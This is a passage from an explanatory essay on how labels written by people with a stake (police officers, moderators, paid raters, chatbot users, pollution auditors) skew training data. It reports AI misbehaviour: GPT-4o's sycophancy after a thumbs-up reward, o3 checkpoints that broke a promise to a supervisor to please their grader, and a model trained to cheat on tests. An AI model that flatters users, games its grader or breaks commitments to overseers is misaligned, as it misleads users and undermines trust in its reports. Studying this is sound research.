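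Cameras reduced the incarceration rate of Black people by 10.5%. The rate for white people rose by 2.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The racial gap shrank by 14%. About a sixth of the effect came from changes in arrests, and most of it came from changes in charging, dismissal and sentencing after arrest.

In interviews, prosecutors and judges described what they had learned from the footage. One prosecutor recalled a report of furtive movements by a man who, on video, "was just sitting there". Another report said a driver had been weaving, but the judge who checked the video saw the driver going round a bend. Another prosecutor had learned to check the video whenever a report said that officers "assisted" someone to the ground.

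The survey asked prosecutors how often they felt certain about what a defendant had done after reading the police report. Before cameras arrived, prosecutors who more often felt certain had larger racial gaps in incarceration than colleagues who drew cases from the same rotation. Their gaps also grew with experience, while those of sceptical prosecutors stayed fairly flat. Reading more reports from the same kind of author seems to have widened the trusting prosecutors' gaps, much as more labels from authors with a stake increase a model's confidence in a wrong figure. After cameras arrived, everyone's gap fell to about the level previously seen only among the most sceptical prosecutors.

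Prosecutors with more exposure to cameras also rated police reports as less reliable. By a rough calculation, this learning accounts for a quarter of the total effect on the gap. However, the survey took place in 2020, after the cameras were introduced, so its measure of trust may not match what each prosecutor believed ten years earlier.

Harrington and Shaffer offer two explanations for why trust stopped mattering. Prosecutors may have used the footage to check the reports, or officers who knew about the cameras may have written more accurate ones. If prosecutors did the correcting, reports from the camera years are as slanted as the older ones, and a team training on them would also need the footage. If officers changed, the later reports are better training data by themselves. The study measured what courts did, not how closely reports matched events, so it can't show which explanation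 is right.

### Cutting the text off before the decision

The obvious remedy for hindsight is to train only on text from before the decision. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, did this for 102,721 American civil cases, forecasting at each filing whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. To enforce the cut-off, they dropped the filing that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. When they compared a case with similar ones or compiled the records of judges and law firms, they used only cases that had ended before that case began. They also trained on the earliest 80% of cases and tested on the latest 20%.

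The forecasts were right 61% of the time, while always guessing that the plaintiff loses would be right for about 44% of the whole sample. When a forecast gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95–97% of the time. These results are plausible for forecasts based on what a litigant could know in advance, and the overall accuracy is much lower than in studies that used the text of the judgment.

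A cut-off removes hindsight, but the parties still wrote most of the earlier filings to win the case. A cut-off based on the official date can also be too late. If the parties agree to settle in March and tell the court in May, filings from April may already reflect the deal.

A language model may also have learned a case's outcome from its training data. Kapoor and colleagues describe how the original GPT-4 could solve most problems on a programming site from before its training data ended but not later ones, which suggests that it had memorised answers. Lera and colleagues used a language model to extract facts from filings in cases begun between 1996 and 2022. If that model's training data included accounts of a case, deleting the final order would not remove what the model had already learned about the outcome.

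For a police stop, the cut-off leaves almost no text. The officer writes the whole narrative afterwards, so the only text from before the search is a radio call and perhaps a licence-plate check.

### Masking the passages that give the answer away

Engineers can instead hide part of the text. The fullest trial of this involved human readers. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that replaces clues to race in police reports with neutral tags. It masks mentions of race, hair and eye colour, places, and people's names, including those of officers, whose beats a prosecutor might know. A prosecutor reads the masked report and records a provisional decision on whether to charge the suspect, then reads the full file and makes a final decision. The prosecutor must explain any change.

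In 30 reports that a person had masked by hand, the program caught 97% of what it should have hidden, and 93% of what it hid was correct. The team then tested how well readers could guess whether a suspect was Black. They used AUC, the chance of ranking a random case with a Black suspect above a random case without one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Reader and evidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model with the full report | 0.92 |
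| Model with the masked report | 0.75 |
| Person with the masked report | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Model with the alleged offence only | 0.63 |

The person did little better than if they had known only the offence, but the model found clues that the person missed. That model was a simple one that averaged the meanings of words, and a current language model would probably find more. Masking that works on people may therefore fail on AI systems.

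Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases with a masked review and 52% of the others, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. The office had shown little sign of racial bias in charging beforehand, so masking had little to correct. Harvard Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* lists pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County, and California has required prosecutors to do a race-blind first review since January 2025. *Blind Justice*, a registry entry by Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024), sets out a randomised trial that should be more informative than the pilot.

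Masking race doesn't change the rest of the officer's account. If officers write "furtive movements" more often about Black drivers, the masked reports still contain that difference. Masking the phrase as well would not help much if the officer chose the surrounding details to support it. In the human-rights cases, researchers had already removed the verdict, but the facts still pointed to it.

In the pilot, prosecutors leaned towards charging in 68% of cases after reading only the masked report, but charged in 57% after seeing everything, a difference that has little to do with race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that masking made suspects seem less human, that prosecutors expected more evidence to turn up, or that they chose "charge" when unsure. Another possibility is that officers' reports make cases look stronger than the photographs and video do.

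### Accounts from opposing sides

A fact is more likely to be true if two writers who want opposite things agree on it. A team could pair the officer's report with the driver's complaint, train on what both accept, and send the disputed claims to reviewers. In the invented stop, both would probably give the same time and road, and the driver would add the request for papers and the bleeding wrist.

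Most drivers never write anything, though, and those who complain had worse encounters than the rest. Two opponents can also both have a reason to stay silent. If the officer overlooked an offence and the driver agreed not to complain, neither will write down what happened.

Pairing the report with a video fails in a different way if the officer watches the video first. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) cites a study in which people who reviewed footage changed their reports to include only what the camera showed. Such a report is a summary of the video, so its agreement with the video is not independent confirmation.

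Officers have a motive to make their reports match the footage. Anderson and colleagues had 1,372 people read an officer's account of shooting a man who, the officer said, had a knife. On a seven-point scale, readers trusted the footage more than the report by 0.39 points when told that the two agreed, and by 2.17 points when told that the video showed no knife. A dataset that pairs reports with footage should therefore record whether the officer wrote the report before or after watching the footage, and keep any version written before.

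### Telling the model who wrote the text

Engineers can also add a line at the top of each account giving the author's role, when they wrote it and what they had at stake. Suppose officers write "furtive movements" in 80% of their accounts of searches, and outside observers who watch footage of similar searches write it in 10%. Without this line, a model trained on 900 accounts by officers and 100 by observers would use the phrase in 73% of its accounts. With it, the model can learn both rates and write as either an officer or an observer would on request.

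The officers' line achieves little on its own. If every account in the training set comes from an officer, the model has no examples of a neutral observer's account, and when asked for one it will probably produce the officer's account in calmer prose. The observers also have to describe ordinary stops. If they only see footage that led to complaints, the model will confuse writing like an observer with describing a worse kind of encounter.

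Even with good examples, an observer's account is still one person's selection of facts, limited by where the camera pointed. If observers answered the same short list of questions for every stop, such as who touched whom and what the driver had been told to do, their omissions would at least be informative.

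## Moderators, paid raters and users who can steer the model

Unlike police officers and doctors, who write labels as a by-product of other work, content moderators and paid raters write them for a living, and their income often depends on how someone else judges their labels.

### A score for agreeing with the reviewer

In 2019, moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, told Casey Newton of The Verge how Cognizant, a contractor that reviewed posts for Facebook, scored their work (*The Trauma Floor*). A moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week. A quality reviewer rechecked 50 or 60 of them, and Facebook's staff rechecked some of the reviewer's decisions. The target was 95% "accuracy". One moderator complained that this number only measured agreement. If he and the reviewer both let through an obvious sale of cocaine, the decision counted as correct.

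The target leaves little room for independent judgement. If the reviewer rechecks 55 decisions and disagrees with three, the score is 94.5%, which misses the target. A moderator who agrees with the reviewer 95% of the time in the long run would miss it in about half of all weeks.

Suppose a moderator is scored on whether a reviewer agrees with their decisions. The moderator is sure that a post breaks the rules, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the reviewer will agree. Leaving the post up has a 70% chance of counting as correct, so the moderator does better to leave it up. The label is then a forecast of the reviewer's decision, and a classifier trained on such labels learns to make the same forecast. A second moderator's opinion wouldn't help much, because both would be guessing what the same reviewer will decide.

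The reviewers have a stake too. One former reviewer told Newton that moderators had threatened him in the car park over decisions he had marked as wrong.

Quotas can also cause wrong labels by leaving moderators too little time. A moderator who makes 1,500 decisions in a 37.5-hour week has 90 seconds for each post, even without breaks, which is too short to watch a ten-minute video. If moderators check only the opening, they will label videos that break the rules in the eighth minute "allowed", and a reviewer who is also in a hurry will label their copy the same way.

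### Complaints that people organise

Moderators mostly see posts that a user has flagged, so users who flag posts partly decide which ones get a careful label. Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie, in *What Is a Flag For?* (2016), describe Operation Smackdown, a campaign whose supporters shared lists of jihadist YouTube videos and instructions for flagging them. They also mention accusations that a conservative group had coordinated flags against pro-gay groups on Facebook. In December 2021 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists and other government critics.

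A campaign like this can distort a classifier even if the moderators are fair. In an invented example, two online communities write 10,000 posts each, and 200 posts in each break the rules. Ordinary users flag 100 of those 200, along with 100 harmless posts. Opponents of community B then flag another 2,000 of its harmless posts. Moderators remove every flagged post that breaks the rules and, because they are rushed, 10% of the flagged posts that don't:

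| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts that break the rules | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged posts that are harmless | 100 | 2,100 |
| Posts removed | 110 | 310 |
| Removals as a share of all posts | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Removals as a share of reviewed posts | 55% | 14% |

Posts from communities A and B break the rules at the same rate. But if engineers count every unflagged post as acceptable, the classifier learns that B's posts are almost three times as likely as A's to break the rules. If they train it only on reviewed posts, it learns that A's are about four times as likely as B's. To correct for this, a team needs to know who flagged each post and when, and moderators need to review a random sample of unflagged posts.

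### What a paid rater may want

The raters who compare chatbot answers can have three different stakes. They may want to save effort, please whoever pays them, or move the model towards their own view. Each stake produces a different kind of bad label:

| Stake | What the rater does | What the reward model learns | Would asking twice expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Clicks at random, or always picks the longer answer | Smaller differences between good and bad answers, or a taste for length | Random clicking, yes; a fixed shortcut, no |
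| Pleasing the payer | Picks the answer the client seems to want | The client's presumed taste | No |
| Moving the model | Picks the answer closest to their own view every time | An exaggerated version of that view | No |

The most practical research so far is on raters who save effort. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who judges a share *η* of the questions carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If careful people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, a rater with *η* = 0.6 picks A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. The reward model still ranks A higher, but the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0.

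Real carelessness may skew labels in one direction as well as shrink the gaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) studied raters who judged whether content was harmful and sometimes contradicted themselves. The less consistent raters were systematically more permissive, and using only the most consistent raters flipped the majority label for 17 prompts. Answering at random wouldn't by itself make raters permissive, but the inconsistent raters may have found the questions harder.

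### Paying for careful ratings

Companies usually check raters by having an expert answer some of the same questions. This works badly for preferences, because two careful people often disagree. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, the rater and the expert agree with probability

½ + 2*η*(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½),

where *p* is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer and *p*ₑ is the same chance for the expert. If both are 0.7 on every question, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who is careful on 80% of the questions agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling those two apart, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take about 10,000 checks.

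Their alternative is to slip some questions in twice and check whether the rater's answers match. The chance of a match is ½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2, where *δ*/2 is how often even a careful rater changes their mind. With *δ* = 0.1, the same two raters give matching answers 95% and 86% of the time, and about 107 repeated questions are enough to tell them apart.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the lowest error rate that any expert check could achieve on four real preference datasets, even if the expert knew the true probabilities. On three of them, reaching a reasonable error rate required inspecting 100 to 500 answers per rater. They point out that a company with the budget for so many expert checks could have the experts do the rating instead. The fourth dataset needed far fewer inspections because most of its choices were clear.

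The comparison comes from the model, and the advantage of repeated questions depends heavily on the assumption that careless raters answer at random. A careless rater who always picks the longer answer would give the same answer each time a question was repeated.

Once the company has a way to check raters, it has to decide how to pay them. Liu and colleagues treat this as a contract. The company announces a payment rule, and the rater chooses how careful to be by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The bonus can be all-or-nothing, paid only if the rater's score passes a threshold, or linear, rising steadily with the score.

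The linear bonus improves faster as the company checks more answers. Under either bonus, the company does worse than it would if it could see exactly how careful each rater was. With *n* checked answers, this shortfall is proportional to 1/*n* under a linear bonus and to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under an all-or-nothing one. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the first shortfall to a quarter and the second to about 44%. The all-or-nothing bonus improves more slowly because a more precise check lets raters safely work closer to the threshold, so they use part of the extra precision to save effort.

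Much the same team studied hidden test questions, often called *golden questions*, whose answers the company already knows. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that good test questions have a clear answer and look like all the other questions. Raters who can spot the test questions can answer only those carefully. Using a few tens of test questions, or up to a hundred, makes that harder.

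To find suitable questions, the team picked the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. They compared the model's choices with those of human raters on six preference datasets. Among the tenth of pairs on which the model was most confident, the choices matched more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets.

They then ran an experiment with 90 paid raters. Some test questions were ordinary pairs chosen this way, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared raters who got every test question right with raters who missed at least one, measuring their accuracy on the remaining questions. The difference was larger when the test questions were ordinary pairs, so those were better at identifying careful raters. The comparison doesn't show that a bonus makes anyone more careful.

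Using a reward model to choose the questions also creates a new stake. Suppose earlier raters favoured long answers. The reward model will then be most confident when one answer is much longer than the other, and a rater who wants the bonus will learn to pick the longer one. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the questions, which would help if the experts don't share that preference.

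### Exaggerating to move an average

A rater who wants to change the model may be very careful. Suppose a company asks five raters how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, from 0 to 10, and plans to train it to match their average answer. The raters want it to be at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 (all honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 (the last rater exaggerates) | 5.6 | 5 |
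| 0, 4, 5, 6, 10 (the first rater responds) | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 (the last rater opens two more accounts) | 5.6 | 6 |

The rater who wants 7 can move the mean closer to 7, from 5 to 5.6, by reporting 10. The median, the middle report, stays at 5 whatever number above 5 this rater reports, and a number below 5 could only move it further from 7. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do, and the median is strategyproof here. The median does not protect against extra accounts, so it would not have stopped the organised flaggers.

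Using the median loses some accuracy. If five people honestly want 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is 0 and its squared errors add up to 2. The mean is 0.4 and its squared errors add up to 1.2. As the number of people grows, with the split kept as even as an odd number allows, the ratio of the median's total to the mean's approaches 2.

The same choice arises when a model fits a line or a more complicated formula to people's reports. Ordinary least squares, which minimises squared errors, behaves like the mean. Minimising absolute errors behaves like the median, and with a suitable rule for ties it is strategyproof for people who want the prediction about themselves to be right. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) proves that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a total squared error less than twice the minimum.

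Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, found that the best guarantee a strategyproof rule can give for a formula with *d* adjustable numbers is exactly *d* + 1 times the minimum squared error. Fitting a single number gives the factor of 2, but a formula with ten adjustable numbers could have 11 times the minimum error. Their rule minimises absolute errors and gives more weight to people whose predictions the formula can move most. Part of its squared error would remain under any setting of the numbers, and this part is never more than the minimum total. The rest is at most *d* times the minimum.

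Choosing partly at random can help, depending on how much people mind large errors. If their dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the error, the best factor for ten adjustable numbers falls from 11 to about 1.8. Randomness doesn't improve the guarantee if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error.

Real data may be far from these worst cases, but the incentive to misreport does exist in practice. Huang and colleagues cite the clothing chain Zara, which used store managers' shipment requests in its forecasts. Managers often inflated these requests when popular items were scarce. They also cite a laboratory study in which people misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof method of fitting a line.

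### One rater against the rest

Reward models are harder to protect than a single number, because raters care about many features of an answer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each rater's preferences from their choices and then train the model to serve the group. In their analysis, an answer has a score on each feature, and its value to a rater is a weighted sum of those scores.

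They prove by example that existing methods are open to manipulation. Call the two features in their example detail and caution. Rater 1 cares only about detail, and rater 2 only about caution:

| | Detail | Caution | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | True total | Total if rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

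If both raters are honest, the method chooses A. If rater 1 lies by answering each comparison as if they disliked caution as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method chooses B. Rater 1's value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The damage can be much larger. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to each of nine raters and answer B is worth nothing to them. The tenth rater gets nothing from A and 0.1 from B. Answer B also mentions sport, which nobody cares about. In the standard model of preferences, more consistent choices imply stronger feelings, so if the tenth rater always picks the answer that mentions sport, they will seem to care about sport enormously. If the method estimates that sport is worth 20 to them, B wins by 20.1 to 9, although its true total is 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one rater who feigns a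 strong preference for an irrelevant feature in this way can reduce the result from nearly the best possible to nearly worthless.

With *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable total value to them. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, following one of them could mean choosing an answer worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others, when another answer is worth almost 1 to everyone.

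To escape this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can combine the features in any proportions, so that making it more detailed never forces it to be less cautious. Their method then has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights on the features from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and do this for every plausible combination of weights.
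4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

With a third rater in the example who, like rater 2, cares only about caution, the three weights on caution are 0, 1 and 1, so the median is 1. The median stays at 1 if rater 1 reports −1 instead of 0. The weights on detail are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 and the method gives no weight to detail, the only thing rater 1 wants.

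The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can shift a median and leave a small opening. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes, provided these cover every way the model might end up behaving. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour, the loss in quality is at most about

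√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

for *d* features and *k* raters. The first term is the cost of using medians instead of means, and more raters reduce it. The second comes from estimating each rater's weights separately, and more raters increase it. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first term, but each rater must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. That is 64 times as many comparisons in total.

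The assumption about features is also doubtful for chatbots, since a more detailed answer is usually longer and a more cautious one is often less direct. The work contains proofs but no trial on real raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

### When there is little to gain by lying

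Many companies pool all the comparisons without tracking who made them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling can protect against exaggeration. Under the paper's assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on people as one that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen rater's choice.

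A rater can then gain only by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. Someone who slightly prefers A, with a score difference of 0.5, would honestly pick it 62% of the time, so always picking it changes the label 38% of the time. Someone with a difference of 5 would honestly pick it 99.3% of the time, so always picking it changes almost no labels. As raters' honest choices become more consistent, pooled training approaches a strategyproof rule.

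This result assumes that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that the chosen features capture what people care about. The rule also counts choices without regard to how strongly people feel. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few desperately want the other, the majority's answer wins, and in the worst case almost all the achievable benefit is lost.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much this matters using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four datasets, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the best achievable total, because the extreme split of opinion didn't occur. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case proofs, but the data come from people with little reason to lie and don't cover a group that recruits its own members as raters.

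Companies can also try to encourage honesty by rewarding accuracy. In *online* training, where feedback arrives in rounds, a company can give more weight to workers who turn out to be right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that such a rule keeps reports honest when the company can check the facts later, for instance by comparing drivers' traffic reports with data from road sensors. The rule's average shortfall from the most accurate worker shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate. With the median, or with weights estimated from workers' agreement, as in Dawid and Skene's method, the shortfall can persist indefinitely. The rule can't help with questions that no later fact will settle, such as which of two poems is better.

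*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead. In its example, a grid operator asks households to choose between pairs of electricity schedules, estimates what each schedule costs them, and pays them so that each household does best when the total cost is lowest. Asking four times as many questions halves the most a household can gain by lying. Each person in that setting has a clear cost in money, which is usually missing when people rate chatbots.

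### User approval as a label

Chatbot users also write labels when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They have a stake in the conversation itself because they usually enjoy hearing that they are right. A user can honestly give a thumbs-up to an answer they liked, but that click may still be a poor label for whether the answer was good for them.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting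 sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded positively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later said that releasing it was "the wrong call".

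The user trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of label as the new training signal. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A rating a week later would at least come after the user had tried the advice. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem that data caused.

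*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that counting how often people choose agreeable answers isn't enough to predict what a reward model will learn. Suppose every answer that disagrees with the user scores 0, while 95% of the answers that agree score 3 and the other 5%, which endorse something dreadful, score −60. Raters would then prefer the agreeing answer in about 90% of comparisons, but agreeing answers would score −0.15 on average. A company therefore has to examine the scores themselves. In this example, training that selects for the highest scores could still favour agreement, because most agreeing answers score 3.

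### Models that side with their grader

The Phoenix moderators learned to predict their reviewer, and a model in training can do something similar. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that does what they want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards.

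Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found a way to separate them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training. They trained each copy, or *checkpoint*, further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One version of the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other version reversed the two preferences.

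The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test. They also gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences in every version. In preliminary experiments with only one preference, models had assumed that everyone else shared it, so a model that followed the grader could have been trying to please the developers.

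A second set of tests makes it less likely that the late checkpoint simply absorbed the documents better. In 14 coding evaluations, the documents described harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training.

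Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models for which they knew the correct answer. These were versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had each trained to please a particular authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority each time. A version trained to cheat on tests for a higher score shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

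The o3 results come from checkpoints without safety training and mostly from coding tasks, so they don't show how often the released model behaved this way. The promise experiment compares only two checkpoints, and the documents themselves seem to have made the models reason more about honesty. At the earlier checkpoint, both versions broke the promise much less often than before they were given the documents.

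The late checkpoint's behaviour gives anyone who trains on labels from people with a stake a reason to worry about more than the model copying their mistakes. If a grader trained on hurried ratings rewards confident answers, a model like this one may give one even when its written reasoning includes the statement that the developers would want it to admit doubt. More training with the same grader would not correct this, because the grader would keep scoring that answer highly.

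## Changing what authors gain from the label

A correction based on an audit goes out of date when authors change their habits. Whoever controls the authors' pay can instead make the true label the profitable one. Companies try this with paid annotators, using bonuses and test questions. The best evidence that it can work on professionals with a strong reason to misreport comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, in western India.

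### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants reported paying about $480 per audit on average. For most of them, the measurements alone should have cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

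Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around two cities. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat $900 per plant from a central pool.
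3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the last quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

The other plants carried on as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19%.

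Across all pollutants, the experiment's estimates imply these approximate figures:

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, by repeat measurement | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, by the auditor's report | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Reporting rate, if auditors never invented a violation | 35% | 86% |

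The new arrangement cut false compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported more readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

The result also appeared within individual audit firms, so it can't be explained by honest auditors being keener to join the scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both arrangements at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements, those under the new one were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The same firms were labelling plants more accurately under the new arrangement than under the old one.

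The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. If nobody rechecked, auditors could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. But every auditor in the scheme got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

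Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The drop came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few very dirty plants also affect the size of the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

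The auditors' reports alone would have made plants under the new arrangement look dirtier. The repeat measurements separate the change in reporting from the change in pollution. A training set that mixes audits from both arrangements needs a field that records which one each auditor worked under.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300 from cleaner air and water. They followed the scheme for only two years and warn that the people doing the rechecks might later start colluding with the auditors.

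### When a false report pays

A simple condition covers much of what the Gujarat scheme changed. Suppose a false report earns its author a gain *g*, the chance of detection is *q*, and the penalty is *F*. For an author who cares only about the average result, lying pays if

*g* > *qF*.

With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed five times the gain to make a false label unprofitable. If the invented hospital gains $4,000 from a false diagnosis of respiratory failure, it must expect to lose more than $20,000 when caught, including the $4,000 it repays. If insurers detect only 2% of false diagnoses, the loss has to exceed $200,000.

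The chance of detection is lower than the chance of a recheck if rechecks miss some false labels. If auditors review 20% of the hospital's cases but recognise only half of the false diagnoses among them, *q* is 10% and the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain.

A penalty that an author can suffer only once, such as dismissal, can deter a single false report but fail to deter many. Suppose an officer would lose six times as much from dismissal as they gain from one false report, and auditors recheck 20% of the year's reports in December. One false report has an expected penalty of 1.2 times its gain, so the officer loses on average by filing it. Ten false reports bring in ten times the gain, with an 89% chance that auditors catch at least one. The expected penalty is then only 5.4 times the gain from one report, so the officer profits on average. Rechecking every week would help, as would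 a separate penalty for each false report.

Authors also have to know how likely they are to be checked. The standard economic theory of deterrence assumes that offenders know how hard the authorities are looking, or at least guess right on average, but real perceptions are often biased (Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser, 2020). In Gujarat the 20% figure was public. There is tentative evidence that the experience of being rechecked mattered too, since auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old arrangement.

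Reducing *g* is often easier than raising *F*, since courts and unions may block very large penalties. Paying auditors from a central pool reduced *g* by removing most of what they earned from a favourable report. Paying them above the market rate could also have raised *F*, because they had more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

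A penalty for one kind of distortion can push authors towards another. Gall and Maniadis raise this problem for scientific misconduct, where a policy that stops one type may increase others. If a police force punishes officers for false statements about recorded encounters but not for leaving the camera off, some officers will leave it off.

### How a higher cost of lying can produce more lies

In the condition above, the gain from a lie is fixed. Gibilisco and Horz (2026), in *Juking the Stats*, analyse a case where the gain depends on what readers believe. In their model, a potential offender decides whether to break the law, and an enforcer, such as a police officer, decides how hard to work and what to report. The enforcer wants to look diligent and so has a reason to misreport. Gibilisco and Horz show that making the data harder to manipulate can increase misreporting.

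Gibilisco (2023) described the mechanism when posting an earlier version. If faking results costs more, the enforcer has more reason to do the job properly, which makes the enforcer's reports more credible. But greater credibility also makes a faked report more valuable to whoever fakes it.

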